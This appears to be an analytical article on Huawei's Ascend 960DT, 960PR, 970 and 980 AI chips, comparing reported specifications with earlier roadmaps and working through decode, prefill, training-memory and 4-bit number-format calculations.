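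Huawei's totals do not help determine the memory bandwidth or the 960PR's FP4 speed. According to Shilov's headline, the chip's performance is double what was expected. That fits the FP4 figure of 8 PFLOPS in ServerNews, which is twice the 4 PFLOPS Huawei announced for the 960 in 2025. But both reports may be based on the same slide, so their agreement adds little evidence.

Peddie (2026) notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that some of the numbers "still need a datasheet". If the 950 chips are a guide, the figures for the 960DT and 960PR are targets for the best version of each.

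### The Ascend 970 and 980

Wang also extended the roadmap by a year. The Ascend 970 is due in 2028 and a new chip, the Ascend 980, in 2029. Huawei said it would keep releasing one generation a year and doubling arithmetic speed, with large gains in memory capacity, memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth. It linked these gains to its "τ (tau) law", a principle it has proposed for improving chips.

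| | Ascend 970, announced 2025 | Ascend 970, reported 2026 | Ascend 980, reported 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Q4 2028 | 2028 | 2029 |
| FP8 speed | 4 PFLOPS | 3.6 PFLOPS | 7.2 PFLOPS |
| FP4 speed | 8 PFLOPS | 14 PFLOPS | 28 PFLOPS |
| Memory | 288 GB | 288 GB | 384 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 14.4 TB/s | 14.4 TB/s | 38.4 TB/s |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 4.4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |

If ServerNews's 2026 figures are right, the 970's FP8 speed is now 10% lower than Huawei announced in 2025, while its FP4 speed is 75% higher. Rounding probably doesn't explain the lower FP8 figure. Although 3.6 would round to 4, Huawei's 2025 roadmap listed the 970 at exactly twice the 960's speed in both formats. Rounding could easily explain the small rise in interconnect bandwidth.

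With the change in FP4, the 970 and 980 are about 3.9 times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, close to the 960PR's ratio of four. The ratio would be exactly four if their FP4 speeds were 14.4 and 28.8 PFLOPS and the source had dropped the decimals. Huawei seems to have decided to devote more of its future chips to 4-bit arithmetic than it planned in 2025. Customers who train or run models in 8 bits would gain nothing from that decision, and on the 970 they would get slightly less speed than Huawei first promised.

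The reported figures only partly support Huawei's promise of continued doubling. FP8 speed would rise 1.8-fold from the 960DT to the 970, and FP4 speed 3.5-fold, though the FP4 gain over the 960PR would be only 1.75-fold. The 980 would then double the 970's speed in both formats. Huawei also describes a large increase in memory capacity, but capacity would stay the same from the 960DT to the 970 and rise by only a third with the 980.

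Memory bandwidth would increase the most, rising by half from the 960DT to the 970 and then 2.7-fold from the 970 to the 980. In FP4, the 970's machine balance would be about 970 operations per byte, up from about 560 under the 2025 plan, which makes the revised chip better suited to prefill than to decode. The 980's faster memory would lower the balance to about 730.

The 960DT's earlier launch may not move later chips forward. If the 970 still launches in the fourth quarter of 2028, it will come seven quarters after the 960DT, whereas the old plan put four quarters between the 960 and the 970. Wang's date of "2028" would also allow an earlier launch, but Huawei has not announced one. ServerNews lists the 970 and 980 as single chips, without PR or DT versions. The 2025 roadmap listed the 960 the same way before Huawei split it, so Huawei could still split the 970 and 980.

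## The Ascend 960DT: memory for decode and training

The 960DT's launch date has changed far more than the chip. The table compares the single Ascend 960 that Xu announced in 2025 with the figures ServerNews reported for the 960DT a year later.

| | Ascend 960, announced 2025 | Ascend 960DT, reported 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Q4 2027 | Q1 2027 |
| FP8 speed | 2 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS |
| FP4 speed | 4 PFLOPS | 4 PFLOPS |
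| Memory | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 or 9.6 TB/s | 9.6 TB/s |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 2.2 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s |
| Chips in the largest SuperPoD | 15,488 | 4,096 |

Memory bandwidth is the only chip specification that may have changed. It is now 9.6 TB/s, but Xu's 2025 speech left the earlier figure unclear. Huawei has either kept the 9.6 TB/s that Forrester gave at the time or raised it by a fifth from 8 TB/s. The SuperPoD has shrunk to about a quarter of the planned number of chips.

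The number formats are also the same. ServerNews lists nine for the 960DT, and Xu listed the same nine in 2025 for Huawei's newer chips. FP32 and HF32 are 32-bit formats, and HF32 is Huawei's faster, less precise variant. FP16 and BF16 use 16 bits, FP8, MXFP8 and HiF8 use 8, and MXFP4 and HiF4 use 4. A chip for both decode and training needs this range because decode can often use 4-bit weights, whereas training usually does most of its multiplications in 16 or 8 bits and keeps some running totals in 32.

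ServerNews doesn't list the 960DT's 16-bit speed, which matters to the many labs that train in BF16. The best version of the 950DT is slightly more than half as fast in 16-bit as in FP8. At the same ratio, the 960DT would reach about 1 PFLOPS in 16-bit.

The 960DT can perform about 417 FP4 operations, or 208 FP8 operations, per byte of memory traffic. The 950DT's figures are 500 and 250, so memory bandwidth has grown faster than arithmetic speed. Violante describes the 960DT as a bet on bandwidth more than on computing power.

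### How fast one chip can decode

The 40-billion-parameter model from the earlier example has 20 GB of weights in a 4-bit format, and the chip must read all of them for each new token. At 9.6 TB/s this takes about 2.1 milliseconds, so one user can get at most about 480 tokens a second. A 950DT would need 5 milliseconds, which limits it to 200 tokens a second. Real speeds would be lower, because programs rarely achieve the full memory bandwidth and the shared scales in a 4-bit format also take up space (about 6% in MXFP4).

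An operator can get past this limit in two ways. Splitting the model over several chips lets each read only part of the weights, but the chips must then exchange messages for every token. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, so reading the weights once can yield more than one token.

Serving many users together spreads the cost of reading the weights, but the chip must still read each user's KV cache separately:

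time per token ≥ (weights + number of users × cache per user) ÷ memory bandwidth

The next table applies this to the example model, using the first section's cache sizes of about 2 GB for 8,000 tokens of context and 25 GB for 100,000.

| Users | Context per user | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens a second, each user | Tokens a second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 tokens | 22 GB | 2.3 ms | 436 | 436 |
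| 10 | 8,000 tokens | 40 GB | 4.2 ms | 240 | 2,400 |
| 50 | 8,000 tokens | 120 GB | 12.5 ms | 80 | 4,000 |
| 134 | 8,000 tokens | 288 GB | 30 ms | 33 | 4,467 |
| 1 | 100,000 tokens | 45 GB | 4.7 ms | 213 | 213 |
| 10 | 100,000 tokens | 270 GB | 28.1 ms | 36 | 356 |

With short contexts, going from one user to ten raises total output more than fivefold and cuts each user's speed by less than half. Beyond ten users, the caches make up most of the data read from memory, and going from 50 users to 134 raises total output by only 12%. Total output can't exceed 4,800 tokens a second with any number of users, because each token requires reading 2 GB of cache. With contexts of 100,000 tokens, the limit is 384 tokens a second.

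The fourth row fills the memory completely, which no operator could do in practice because the software needs some working space. Reading all 288 GB takes 30 milliseconds, so when the memory is full of data that every step needs, each user gets at most 33 tokens a second. A 950DT would take 36 milliseconds to read its 144 GB. It would have room for 62 of these users and produce about 1,700 tokens a second in total, so the 960DT would produce about 2.6 times as much. That ratio is slightly higher than the 2.4-fold increase in bandwidth because the weights take up a smaller share of the larger memory.

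Filling the memory is often a poor choice. Huawei's April 2026 slides list latency below 20 milliseconds as a requirement for AI agents. If that means the time per token, the 960DT can read at most 192 GB per step, enough for 86 users with 8,000 tokens each. Serving 86 users instead of filling the memory cuts the number of users by 36% but total output by only 4%, and each user gets answers 50% faster.

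The caches also limit how much of its arithmetic speed the chip can use in decode. Without them, about 104 users would reach the balance of 417 operations per byte. With 2 GB of cache each, 134 users reach only about 37 operations per byte, not counting attention, and adding users could not raise that above 40. Over 90% of the 960DT's FP4 speed would go unused, so doubling it, as Huawei has done on the 960PR, would do almost nothing for this kind of decode.

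When a mixture-of-experts model serves one user, the chip reads only the experts that the current token needs, so decode is much faster than if the chip read the whole model. With many users, the tokens in a batch need different experts, and the chip reads most of the weights. The full model has to fit in memory in either case. A model of 10 trillion parameters takes 5 TB at 4 bits per parameter, which requires at least 18 of these chips before counting any user's context.

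### Moving context out of the chip's memory

Contexts are getting longer. In its slides, Huawei cites business uses with 30,000 to more than 100,000 tokens per input and expects agents to need KV caches of one to ten terabytes. Ten terabytes would fill the memory of 35 Ascend 960DT chips.

One response is to keep part of the cache on SSDs, which are far cheaper per gigabyte than HBM but far slower. This works for context that the model doesn't need at every step, such as a conversation whose user has stopped typing, or passages that a selective form of attention can skip. Huawei's slides describe software that saves caches on its storage systems so that chips don't have to process the same text again. Huawei claims this cuts the wait for the first token by up to 90% on long inputs. However, that saving is mostly in prefill.

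The Chinese AI company MiniMax reports that its M4 model, which moves KV cache to SSDs, produces 1,589 tokens a second per 950DT chip during decode (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). At that rate, a chip with 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth can read at most about 2.5 GB for each token. M4 must therefore need little data per token once the users in a batch share each read of the weights.

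If memory bandwidth limits M4, a 960DT could produce about 3,800 tokens a second. If the SSDs or the links between chips are the limit, the gain would be smaller. MiniMax measured its own model, and the result depends as much on M4's design as on the chip. It is still a better guide to the 950DT's decode speed than Huawei's general claims, because it gives a rate per chip for a named model.

### HiZQ, Huawei's in-house memory

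US export controls have cut Huawei off from the latest AI memory made by the three leading suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Huawei therefore designs its own. The 960DT probably uses a version of HiZQ, the memory in the 950DT, since Huawei developed HiZQ for decode and training.

Doubling the amount of the same memory would give the 960DT 288 GB at 8 TB/s. To reach 9.6 TB/s, Huawei needs memory with 20% more bandwidth per gigabyte, which suggests a faster version of HiZQ or a different arrangement of it. The launch date therefore depends on the memory being ready as well as the processor.

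According to Bloomberg, Huawei has given few details about how it produces the memory. It has not publicly identified the company that makes the memory dies or the one that stacks them. The most specific technical description is in *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. It describes Huawei's HBM as having 64 channels and a 4,096-bit interface, twice the width in the HBM4 standard, with five layers joined by wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonding. The article doesn't use the name HiZQ or give a source for these details.

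A wide interface would make sense for a company without access to the most advanced manufacturing. Bandwidth is the number of data wires multiplied by the speed of each, so with more wires, each can run more slowly. If the 960DT had four stacks with 4,096 wires each, every wire would need to carry about 4.7 gigabits a second, compared with 8 in the HBM4 standard.

Hybrid bonding helps fit in that many wires. Conventional HBM joins its layers with tiny balls of solder, while hybrid bonding presses copper contacts directly together, which allows more and shorter connections. In the wafer-to-wafer version, the manufacturer bonds whole wafers before cutting them into separate stacks, so it can't discard faulty dies first. If 90% of the dies on each wafer work, only 59% of five-layer stacks have no faulty die, though spare circuits can make some of the others usable.

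The five layers are hard to reconcile with the 960DT's capacity. A die in current HBM holds about 3 GB, or 4 GB at most, so five layers would give no more than 20 GB per stack. A chip with 288 GB would need at least 15 such stacks, about twice as many as most of today's large AI chips carry. Perhaps Huawei uses much larger dies, or "five layers" refers to something other than the number of memory dies. Until Huawei publishes details, this description is tentative at best.

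### What training needs from memory and interconnect

The earlier figure of 16 bytes per parameter comes from a common training recipe that uses 16-bit arithmetic and the Adam optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes.

| Stored for each parameter | Bytes | Model with 40 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 | 80 GB |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 80 GB |
| More precise copy of the weight, 32-bit | 4 | 160 GB |
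| Running average of the gradient, 32-bit | 4 | 160 GB |
| Running average of the squared gradient, 32-bit | 4 | 160 GB |
| Total | 16 | 640 GB |

Training keeps the precise copy because each step changes a weight only slightly, and a 16-bit number would often round the change away. At 16 bytes per parameter, 288 GB holds the state of 18 billion parameters, so the 40-billion-parameter model needs at least three chips. Keeping both running averages in 16 bits would cut the total to 12 bytes per parameter and raise the limit to 24 billion parameters per chip.

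The practical limit is lower because a chip must also store activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that it needs for the backward pass. Their size depends on how much text the chip processes at once. A lab can discard some of them and recompute them later, which saves memory but slows training.

Larger models have to be spread over many chips. Each chip can hold a slice of every layer, a few whole layers, or some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Every method adds traffic between chips. Slicing layers means combining partial results within each layer, while spreading out the experts means sending each token's data to the chips that hold the experts it needs and back.

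The 960DT's interconnect looks like its main weakness for training. Its arithmetic speed is twice the 950DT's, but its interconnect bandwidth is only a tenth higher. The 950DT can do 500 FP8 operations in the time it takes to exchange one byte with other chips, and the 960DT can do about 909. Unless software reduces the traffic or overlaps more of it with computation, the 960DT will spend more of its time waiting for data. When Xu introduced the 950DT, he named interconnect bandwidth and memory bandwidth as main requirements of both decode and training.

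Such waiting already slows training. The Chinese news site ifeng reported that in Huawei's simulations of 100,000-chip clusters, training often used less than 30% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed.

Training the largest models in a reasonable time takes far more chips than fitting them in memory. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip design company HiSilicon, told journalists in September 2026 that six or seven Chinese labs would aim to train models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters over the next two years, according to the press release from LiveNews.co.nz. At 16 bytes per parameter, these models need 160 to 640 TB of memory, which is what about 560 to 2,200 960DTs hold. Even the largest would fit in one SuperPoD of 4,096 chips, with almost half the memory left for activations.

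But one SuperPoD would be too slow. Suppose a lab trains a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters, 500 billion of them active for each token, on 50 trillion tokens. At 6 operations per active parameter per token, this takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations. If the chips ran in FP8 at 30% of their peak speed, one SuperPoD would need almost two years, while 100,000 chips would need about a month. In 16-bit arithmetic, both times would roughly double.

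Labs may therefore be unable to train such models on the 960DT in spring 2027, even if the chip is ready in the first quarter. Huawei plans to start selling the air-cooled Ascend 960 SuperPoD in the third quarter and the liquid-cooled version in the fourth, Wallstreetcn reported from the September conference.

### Large models trained on Ascend chips

Labs have already trained large models on older Ascend chips, though the best-documented examples are Huawei's own. In 2025 the company described Pangu Ultra, a 135-billion-parameter model trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. The training took about 10^25 operations, roughly a fifteenth of the hypothetical run above. Huawei also trained Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% of their peak speed. These runs show that Ascend hardware can pretrain a large model, at least when the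 engineers who built the system run it.

DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI labs, had more trouble training on Ascend chips. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that the company tried to train its next model on them, met persistent technical problems even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips for training while keeping Ascend for inference. People in the industry told the newspaper that Ascend chips had stability problems, slower links between chips and weaker software than Nvidia's.

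By June 2026, a team led by Huawei had post-trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek model on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to James (2026), *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, which cites the Shenzhen government. Post-training refines a pretrained model, usually on far less data than pretraining used. The team updated all the parameters, which would take about 26 TB of memory at 16 bytes each. That is a fifth of the total memory on 1,000 chips with 128 GB each. The result shows that Ascend chips can hold and update a model this large, but it is weak evidence that they could run for months without serious failures, as pretraining requires.

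Huawei says developers have natively trained more than 40 models on Ascend chips and CANN, its software for programming them. The figure comes from Wang's September keynote, published by 杨 (2026) in *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*. Wang also said that Ascend is the only Chinese technology that supports pretraining. The published text doesn't include the models' names or sizes, and a count that includes small models would be weak evidence about frontier training. The claim that people outside Huawei now make up 61% of CANN's developers is more informative, because outside labs need software they can fix without waiting for Huawei's engineers.

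On 17 September 2026, Xu praised the 950DT's training tests and told journalists that many models would train on it from 2027, with supply as the main limit. Bloomberg reported the same day that leading Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, still relied largely on Nvidia chips for training and used more domestic chips to run the finished models. These accounts can both be true, because Xu was describing tests and a forecast, while Bloomberg was describing current practice.

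Bloomberg's account is the stronger evidence of what labs trust today, because Xu gave no figures and was promoting his own product. But labs' reliance on Nvidia doesn't prove that the 950DT is unsuitable, because the chip had barely reached customers by then and moving a training system to new chips takes months of work.

中财网 goes further than Xu, citing analysts' research that several unnamed model developers have confirmed the 950DT can support training models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters. Liao gave the same range for the labs' ambitions, so the analysts may have turned a statement about plans into one about test results.

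The 960DT has the arithmetic speed and memory to train frontier models if a lab can get enough of the chips. It is much less certain that tens of thousands of them can work together reliably for months, and the modest increase in interconnect bandwidth makes this harder. DeepSeek may provide the first substantial test. It plans to use Ascend 950 chips as the main training hardware for its V5 model in 2027, according to a November report listed in Digitimes' *News tagged Ascend* (2026). DeepSeek had earlier planned to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models. A successful V5 run would show that an outside lab can pretrain a frontier model with Huawei's software and interconnect technology, on which the 960DT also depends.

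## The Ascend 960PR: 4-bit computing for prefill and recommendation

The 960PR has a quarter of the 960DT's memory bandwidth and twice its 4-bit speed. ServerNews reports that the chip has 192 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 2.4 TB/s, an interconnect bandwidth of 2.2 TB/s, and peak speeds of 2 PFLOPS in FP8 and 8 PFLOPS in FP4. The table compares it with two chips from the 2025 roadmap, its predecessor the 950PR and the single Ascend 960 that Huawei later split in two.

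| | 950PR, roadmap | Ascend 960, announced 2025 | Ascend 960PR, reported 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 speed | 1 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS |
| FP4 speed | 2 PFLOPS | 4 PFLOPS | 8 PFLOPS |
| Memory | 128 GB | 288 GB | 192 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 8 or 9.6 TB/s | 2.4 TB/s |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 2 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s |

The doubling in Shilov's headline applies only to FP4 speed, up from the 4 PFLOPS that Huawei announced for the single 960. FP8 speed is unchanged, and memory capacity is a third lower than in the 2025 plan. Bandwidth is 70% lower if Huawei had planned 8 TB/s, and 75% lower if it had planned the 9.6 TB/s that Tom's Hardware and Forrester listed. Customers who run models in 8 bits therefore get less for their money from the 960PR than they would have from the chip Huawei first described, unless Huawei charges less for it.

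The 960PR is four times as fast as the 950PR at FP4 and twice as fast at FP8. Its memory capacity and bandwidth are both exactly 50% higher, so Huawei could build it with 50% more of the 950PR's low-cost HiBL memory. ServerNews doesn't name the memory type. If it is HiBL, the 960PR depends less on new memory technology than the 960DT does, and the 960PR's later launch date is more likely to be due to work on the processor.

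The 950PR's versions were 11–22% slower in FP4 than the roadmap figure. A similar shortfall would give the 960PR 6.2 to 7.1 PFLOPS, well above the 4 PFLOPS announced for the 960DT.

### Why FP4 could run four times as fast as FP8

On the 960DT, as on many AI chips, FP4 is twice as fast as FP8, because wires and buffers that carry one 8-bit number can carry two 4-bit ones. ServerNews doesn't explain why FP4 is four times as fast as FP8 on the 960PR, but the design of multipliers may be the reason. A multiplier combines every significant bit of one number with every significant bit of the other, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. A common FP8 format has four significant bits, which makes 16 combinations, and the usual FP4 format has two, which makes 4. A designer can therefore fit about four FP4 multipliers in the space of one FP8 multiplier, if the chip has enough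 wiring to keep them supplied with data.

Huawei's own HiF4 has three significant bits and needs 9 combinations, so its multipliers save less space, but the format saves circuitry elsewhere. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* (2026), which defines HiF4, argues that the format's large blocks let a chip do most of a matrix multiplication in simple integer arithmetic, with fewer floating-point steps. Nvidia has also favored FP4 on some chips, such as Blackwell Ultra, whose dense FP4 speed is about three times its FP8 speed.

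The 8 PFLOPS figure more likely reflects a real increase in FP4 circuits than an assumption of sparsity, though only a datasheet can settle it. If the figure did assume sparsity, the dense speed would be 4 PFLOPS, no higher than the 960DT's. But chips that can skip zeros usually do so in FP8 as well, and the 960PR's FP8 figure has not doubled.

### Prefill in one second

The 40-billion-parameter example model needs 8 × 10^15 operations to process a 100,000-token prompt, plus about as many for attention. At its peak FP4 speed, the 960PR would complete the non-attention operations in one second.

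| Prefill of 100,000 tokens | 960PR | 960DT |
|---|---|---|
| FP8, without attention | 4 s | 4 s |
| FP4, without attention | 1 s | 2 s |
| FP4, with attention in FP8 | 5 s | 6 s |
| FP4, with attention also in FP4 | 2 s | 4 s |

The third row is closer to current practice, because most software that uses 4-bit arithmetic keeps attention in 8 or 16 bits. The 960PR would then be only 1.2 times as fast as the 960DT. Researchers at Tsinghua University showed in 2025 that attention can also run in 4 bits on Nvidia chips, but operators would have to check that this works for their own models. The 960PR would therefore help most with models whose attention needs little computation, or with prompts short enough that attention adds little work.

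Real times would be longer, partly because the chip's vector units have to do some of the attention work and usually also convert numbers to 4 bits. ServerNews doesn't give the vector units' speed. If Huawei has quadrupled FP4 speed over the 950PR without speeding up the vector units to match, the matrix units will sometimes sit idle.

Very short prompts don't benefit. Reading the model's 20 GB of weights takes the 960PR 8.3 milliseconds, and in that time it could do the FP4 arithmetic for about 830 tokens. With fewer tokens than that, memory bandwidth limits the speed, and below about 420 tokens the 960DT is faster. An operator can avoid this by processing several short prompts together.

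### The cost in decode

For a single user, the 960PR can decode at most 120 tokens a second with the example model, compared with 480 for the 960DT and 200 for the older 950DT.

The 960PR is still at a disadvantage when serving many users at once. If each user has a 2 GB KV cache and should wait no more than 20 milliseconds per token, the 960PR can read 48 GB per step, enough for 14 users. The 960DT can serve 86 under the same conditions.

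Suppose one user sends the 100,000-token prompt and gets a 1,000-token answer. The chip reads about 45 GB of weights and KV cache to generate each token of the answer. The times below are for FP4 and exclude attention arithmetic.

| | Prefill | Decode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 960PR for both stages | 1 s | 18.8 s | 19.8 s |
| 960DT for both stages | 2 s | 4.7 s | 6.7 s |
| 960PR for prefill, 960DT for decode | 1 s | 4.7 s | 5.7 s |

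Sending the cache from one chip to the other would add about 11 milliseconds at the full 2.2 TB/s, or 23 milliseconds if that figure counts traffic in both directions. The transfer would take much less time than either stage, provided the network between the chips runs close to the announced speed.

Adding the 960PR saves this user only one second out of 6.7. The better argument for it is cost, because a 960PR can prefill twice as many such prompts as a 960DT in the same time and leaves the 960DT's expensive memory free for decode. How much an operator saves depends on the two chips' prices.

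### Recommendation systems

When Xu introduced the 950PR in 2025, he said that prefill and recommendation both use arithmetic heavily and that, with a layered memory system, neither necessarily needs a large memory on the chip. He also said that internet companies were moving to generative recommenders, whose work resembles prefill.

A small generative recommender might have 1 billion parameters and treat each of a user's last 8,000 actions as a token. Processing that history takes 1.6 × 10^13 operations, excluding attention. At peak speed, the 960PR would take 2 milliseconds to do this in FP4 and 8 milliseconds in FP8, while reading the weights takes only 0.2 milliseconds. Recommenders often have to answer within tens of milliseconds, so the time FP4 saves could be used for a larger model or a longer history.

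The size of the lookup tables is a separate problem. They store an embedding, a list of numbers that describes an item or user, for each of perhaps billions of items and users. Xu spoke of petabyte-scale tables, and one petabyte would fill the memory of about 5,200 Ascend 960PRs. He proposed combining Ascend chips with the TaiShan 950, a Huawei machine built from general-purpose processors, and keeping the tables in a shared memory pool.

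Each request needs only a tiny part of such a table. If each embedding takes 1 KB, a history of 8,000 actions requires 8 MB, which the 960PR's interconnect could in principle carry in about 4 microseconds. In practice, thousands of small, scattered reads take longer than one large read of the same total size, so the delay of each read matters more than the bandwidth. The 960PR suits the arithmetic in these systems well, but the speed of the lookups depends on the machine around it.

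Most published tests of 4-bit arithmetic use language models, so a company whose revenue depends on small differences in ranking quality would need its own tests before running a recommender in FP4.

### How a block of 4-bit numbers shares a scale

In a common 4-bit layout called E2M1, the 16 patterns represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. To cover other values, software divides each number in a block by the block's shared scale and rounds the result to the nearest of these values. Multiplying by the scale then recovers an approximation of the original number.

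The table shows this for a block of four numbers. A scale of 0.4 fits the block best, because it turns the largest number into exactly 6.

| Original number | 2.4 | −1.3 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 0.4 | 6 | −3.25 | 1.375 | 0.15 |
| Rounded to 4 bits | 6 | −3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Restored | 2.4 | −1.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Restored, with a scale of 0.5 instead | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the last row, where the scale has to be a power of two, the largest number is off by 17%. An unusually large value, or outlier, causes larger errors in the other numbers. If the first number were 24 instead of 2.4, the scale would have to rise to 4, and the other three numbers would come back as −2, 0 and 0.

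A format's designer can limit this damage with smaller blocks or more precise scales, but both take up extra bits.

| | MXFP4 | NVFP4 | HiF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Industry group | Nvidia | Huawei |
| Values per block | 32 | 16 | 64 |
| 4-bit values, with either sign | 0 to 6, unevenly spaced | 0 to 6, unevenly spaced | 0 to 1.75 in steps of 0.25 |
| Block scale | 8 bits, powers of two only | 8 bits, with 3 fraction bits | 8 bits, with 2 fraction bits |
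| Additional scaling | None | One 32-bit scale for the whole matrix | 24 one-bit factors per block |
| Average bits per value | 4.25 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Weights of the 40-billion-parameter model | 21.3 GB | 22.5 GB | 22.5 GB |

The one-bit factors are what set HiF4 apart. Each run of eight values in a block has a factor of 1 or 2, and so does each run of four:

value = block scale × (1 or 2) × (1 or 2) × 4-bit number

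Suppose the block scale is 1. Four values that go up to 7 need both factors set to 2, which makes the steps between representable numbers 1. Four values elsewhere in the block that stay below 1.75 can have both factors set to 1, which reduces the steps to 0.25. Applying the factors takes little computation. *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs* (2026), a study of Huawei's formats, explains that the hardware can add the exponents as integers and shift bits instead of doing a floating-point multiplication for each scale.

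HiF4's evenly spaced steps also reduce rounding errors for the larger values in a group. E2M1 has no value between 4 and 6, so rounding a 5 produces a 20% error. HiF4's rounding error is at most about 11% for 4-bit numbers between 1 and 1.75.

HiF4's weakness is its large block. An outlier raises the scale for 63 other values, compared with 15 in NVFP4, and the one-bit factors can offset that only up to fourfold. The three values that share both factors with the outlier are affected most, rounding to zero if they are smaller than 1/14 of it. In NVFP4, the threshold is about 1/24. HiF4 does better than NVFP4 for values in other runs of eight, where the threshold can be as low as about 1/56. Which format is more accurate therefore depends on how often outliers occur and how they cluster, which only tests on real models can show.

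### Why both weights and activations must be in 4 bits

Many "4-bit" models store only their weights in 4 bits. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, store most of their weights in MXFP4 but normally use 16 bits for activations, the intermediate results that the weights multiply. On a chip that can multiply only numbers of the same bit length, the software or hardware first expands the weights to 16 bits, so the multiplication runs at 16-bit speed.

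This still speeds up decode but does almost nothing for prefill. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, the 960PR would need 4 seconds for the example prompt, the same as in FP8 or on the 960DT. The chip reaches the fourfold speed only when both numbers in each multiplication have 4 bits.

Activations are harder to round than weights. A developer can convert the weights once, check the result and correct it, but activations change with every prompt, so the chip has to convert them while the model runs. For HiF4, the chip has to find the largest value in each block of 64, each run of eight and each run of four. Activations in language models also tend to have large outliers, often in the same few positions.

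One remedy is to rotate the numbers before rounding. Rotating the pair (8, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (5.7, 5.7), which has no outlier. An opposite adjustment to the weights keeps the result of the multiplication the same. Real systems rotate many numbers at a time. The extra step takes some computing, but much less than the multiplication that follows.

Programmers also need software libraries that use the 4-bit circuits well. Shan and Patel (2026) report in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek released Ascend support for several of its libraries on 30 September 2026, including DeepGEMM for matrix multiplication and FlashMLA for attention. They benchmarked the 950PR's arithmetic and memory, and they consider Huawei's software ecosystem already mature. That is a good sign for the 960PR, but its HiF4 arithmetic will need new code because the 950 chips don't have it.

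### How much accuracy 4-bit inference loses

When Xu announced HiF4 in 2025, he promised it would be more precise than other 4-bit formats on the market. Research since then, most of it from Huawei, gives his claim some support.

*HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* compares HiF4 with NVFP4 on several model families, including LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral, and on the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 and LongCat. HiF4 had the higher average accuracy across a range of tasks. Both formats use 4.5 bits per value, so neither had a storage advantage. HiF4 could still have done worse on particular tasks, and Huawei has an interest in the result. *SharQ* (2026), a paper on combining 4-bit inference with sparse activations, includes HiF4 among the formats it tests, so researchers have begun to treat it as a standard point of comparison.

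Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs*, tested HiF4 and the 8-bit HiF8 on weights and activations together, and also on the KV cache. Accuracy collapsed with 4-bit integer formats but not with HiF4. Plain 4-bit integers handle outliers badly, so they are easier to beat than NVFP4. The researchers also found that HiF4 works with existing methods for converting trained models, so operators may not have to retrain a model to run it on the 960PR.

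A large model can lose little accuracy when converted to a well-tuned 4-bit format, according to tests by Nvidia, which sells the hardware it tested. In June 2025, the company reported that converting DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, from FP8 to NVFP4 lowered its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 85% to 84%. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 89% to 91%, which is probably noise, since the competition has only 30 problems.

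Egiazarian and colleagues were more critical in *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (September 2025). They found that MXFP4's power-of-two scales cause large errors, and that NVFP4's small blocks cancel out the benefit of some standard remedies for outliers. With a conversion method designed for these formats, MXFP4 came close to NVFP4's accuracy. That result matters to Huawei's customers before HiF4 hardware arrives, because the 950 chips already support MXFP4.

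In the same paper's tests on Nvidia's B200, individual layers ran up to 3.6 times as fast in 4 bits as in 16, but whole models ran at most 2.2 times as fast. The B200's peak FP4 speed is four times its peak 16-bit speed, so whole models achieved at most a little over half of the theoretical speedup. If the 960PR behaves similarly, it will be well under twice as fast as the 960DT in real prefill.

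These accuracy tests use benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro, which have short prompts, while the 960PR is meant for prompts of tens of thousands of tokens. A good score on short questions doesn't show that a model can still find one clause in a 300-page contract. Rounding errors made during prefill also remain in the KV cache, which the decode chip reads for every token of the answer.

### Training in 4 bits

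A model trained with 4-bit rounding should lose less accuracy when it runs in 4 bits, so progress in FP4 training would make the 960PR more useful even though Huawei doesn't intend the chip for training.

In September 2025, Nvidia described a 12-billion-parameter model that it trained on 10 trillion tokens, with most of the matrix multiplications in NVFP4. Nvidia kept some sensitive layers in higher precision and used rotations to control outliers. The model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 62.62% for a version trained in FP8, though it did somewhat worse on coding. In a smaller experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model needed 36% more training text with MXFP4 than with NVFP4 to reach the same loss, a measure of prediction error.

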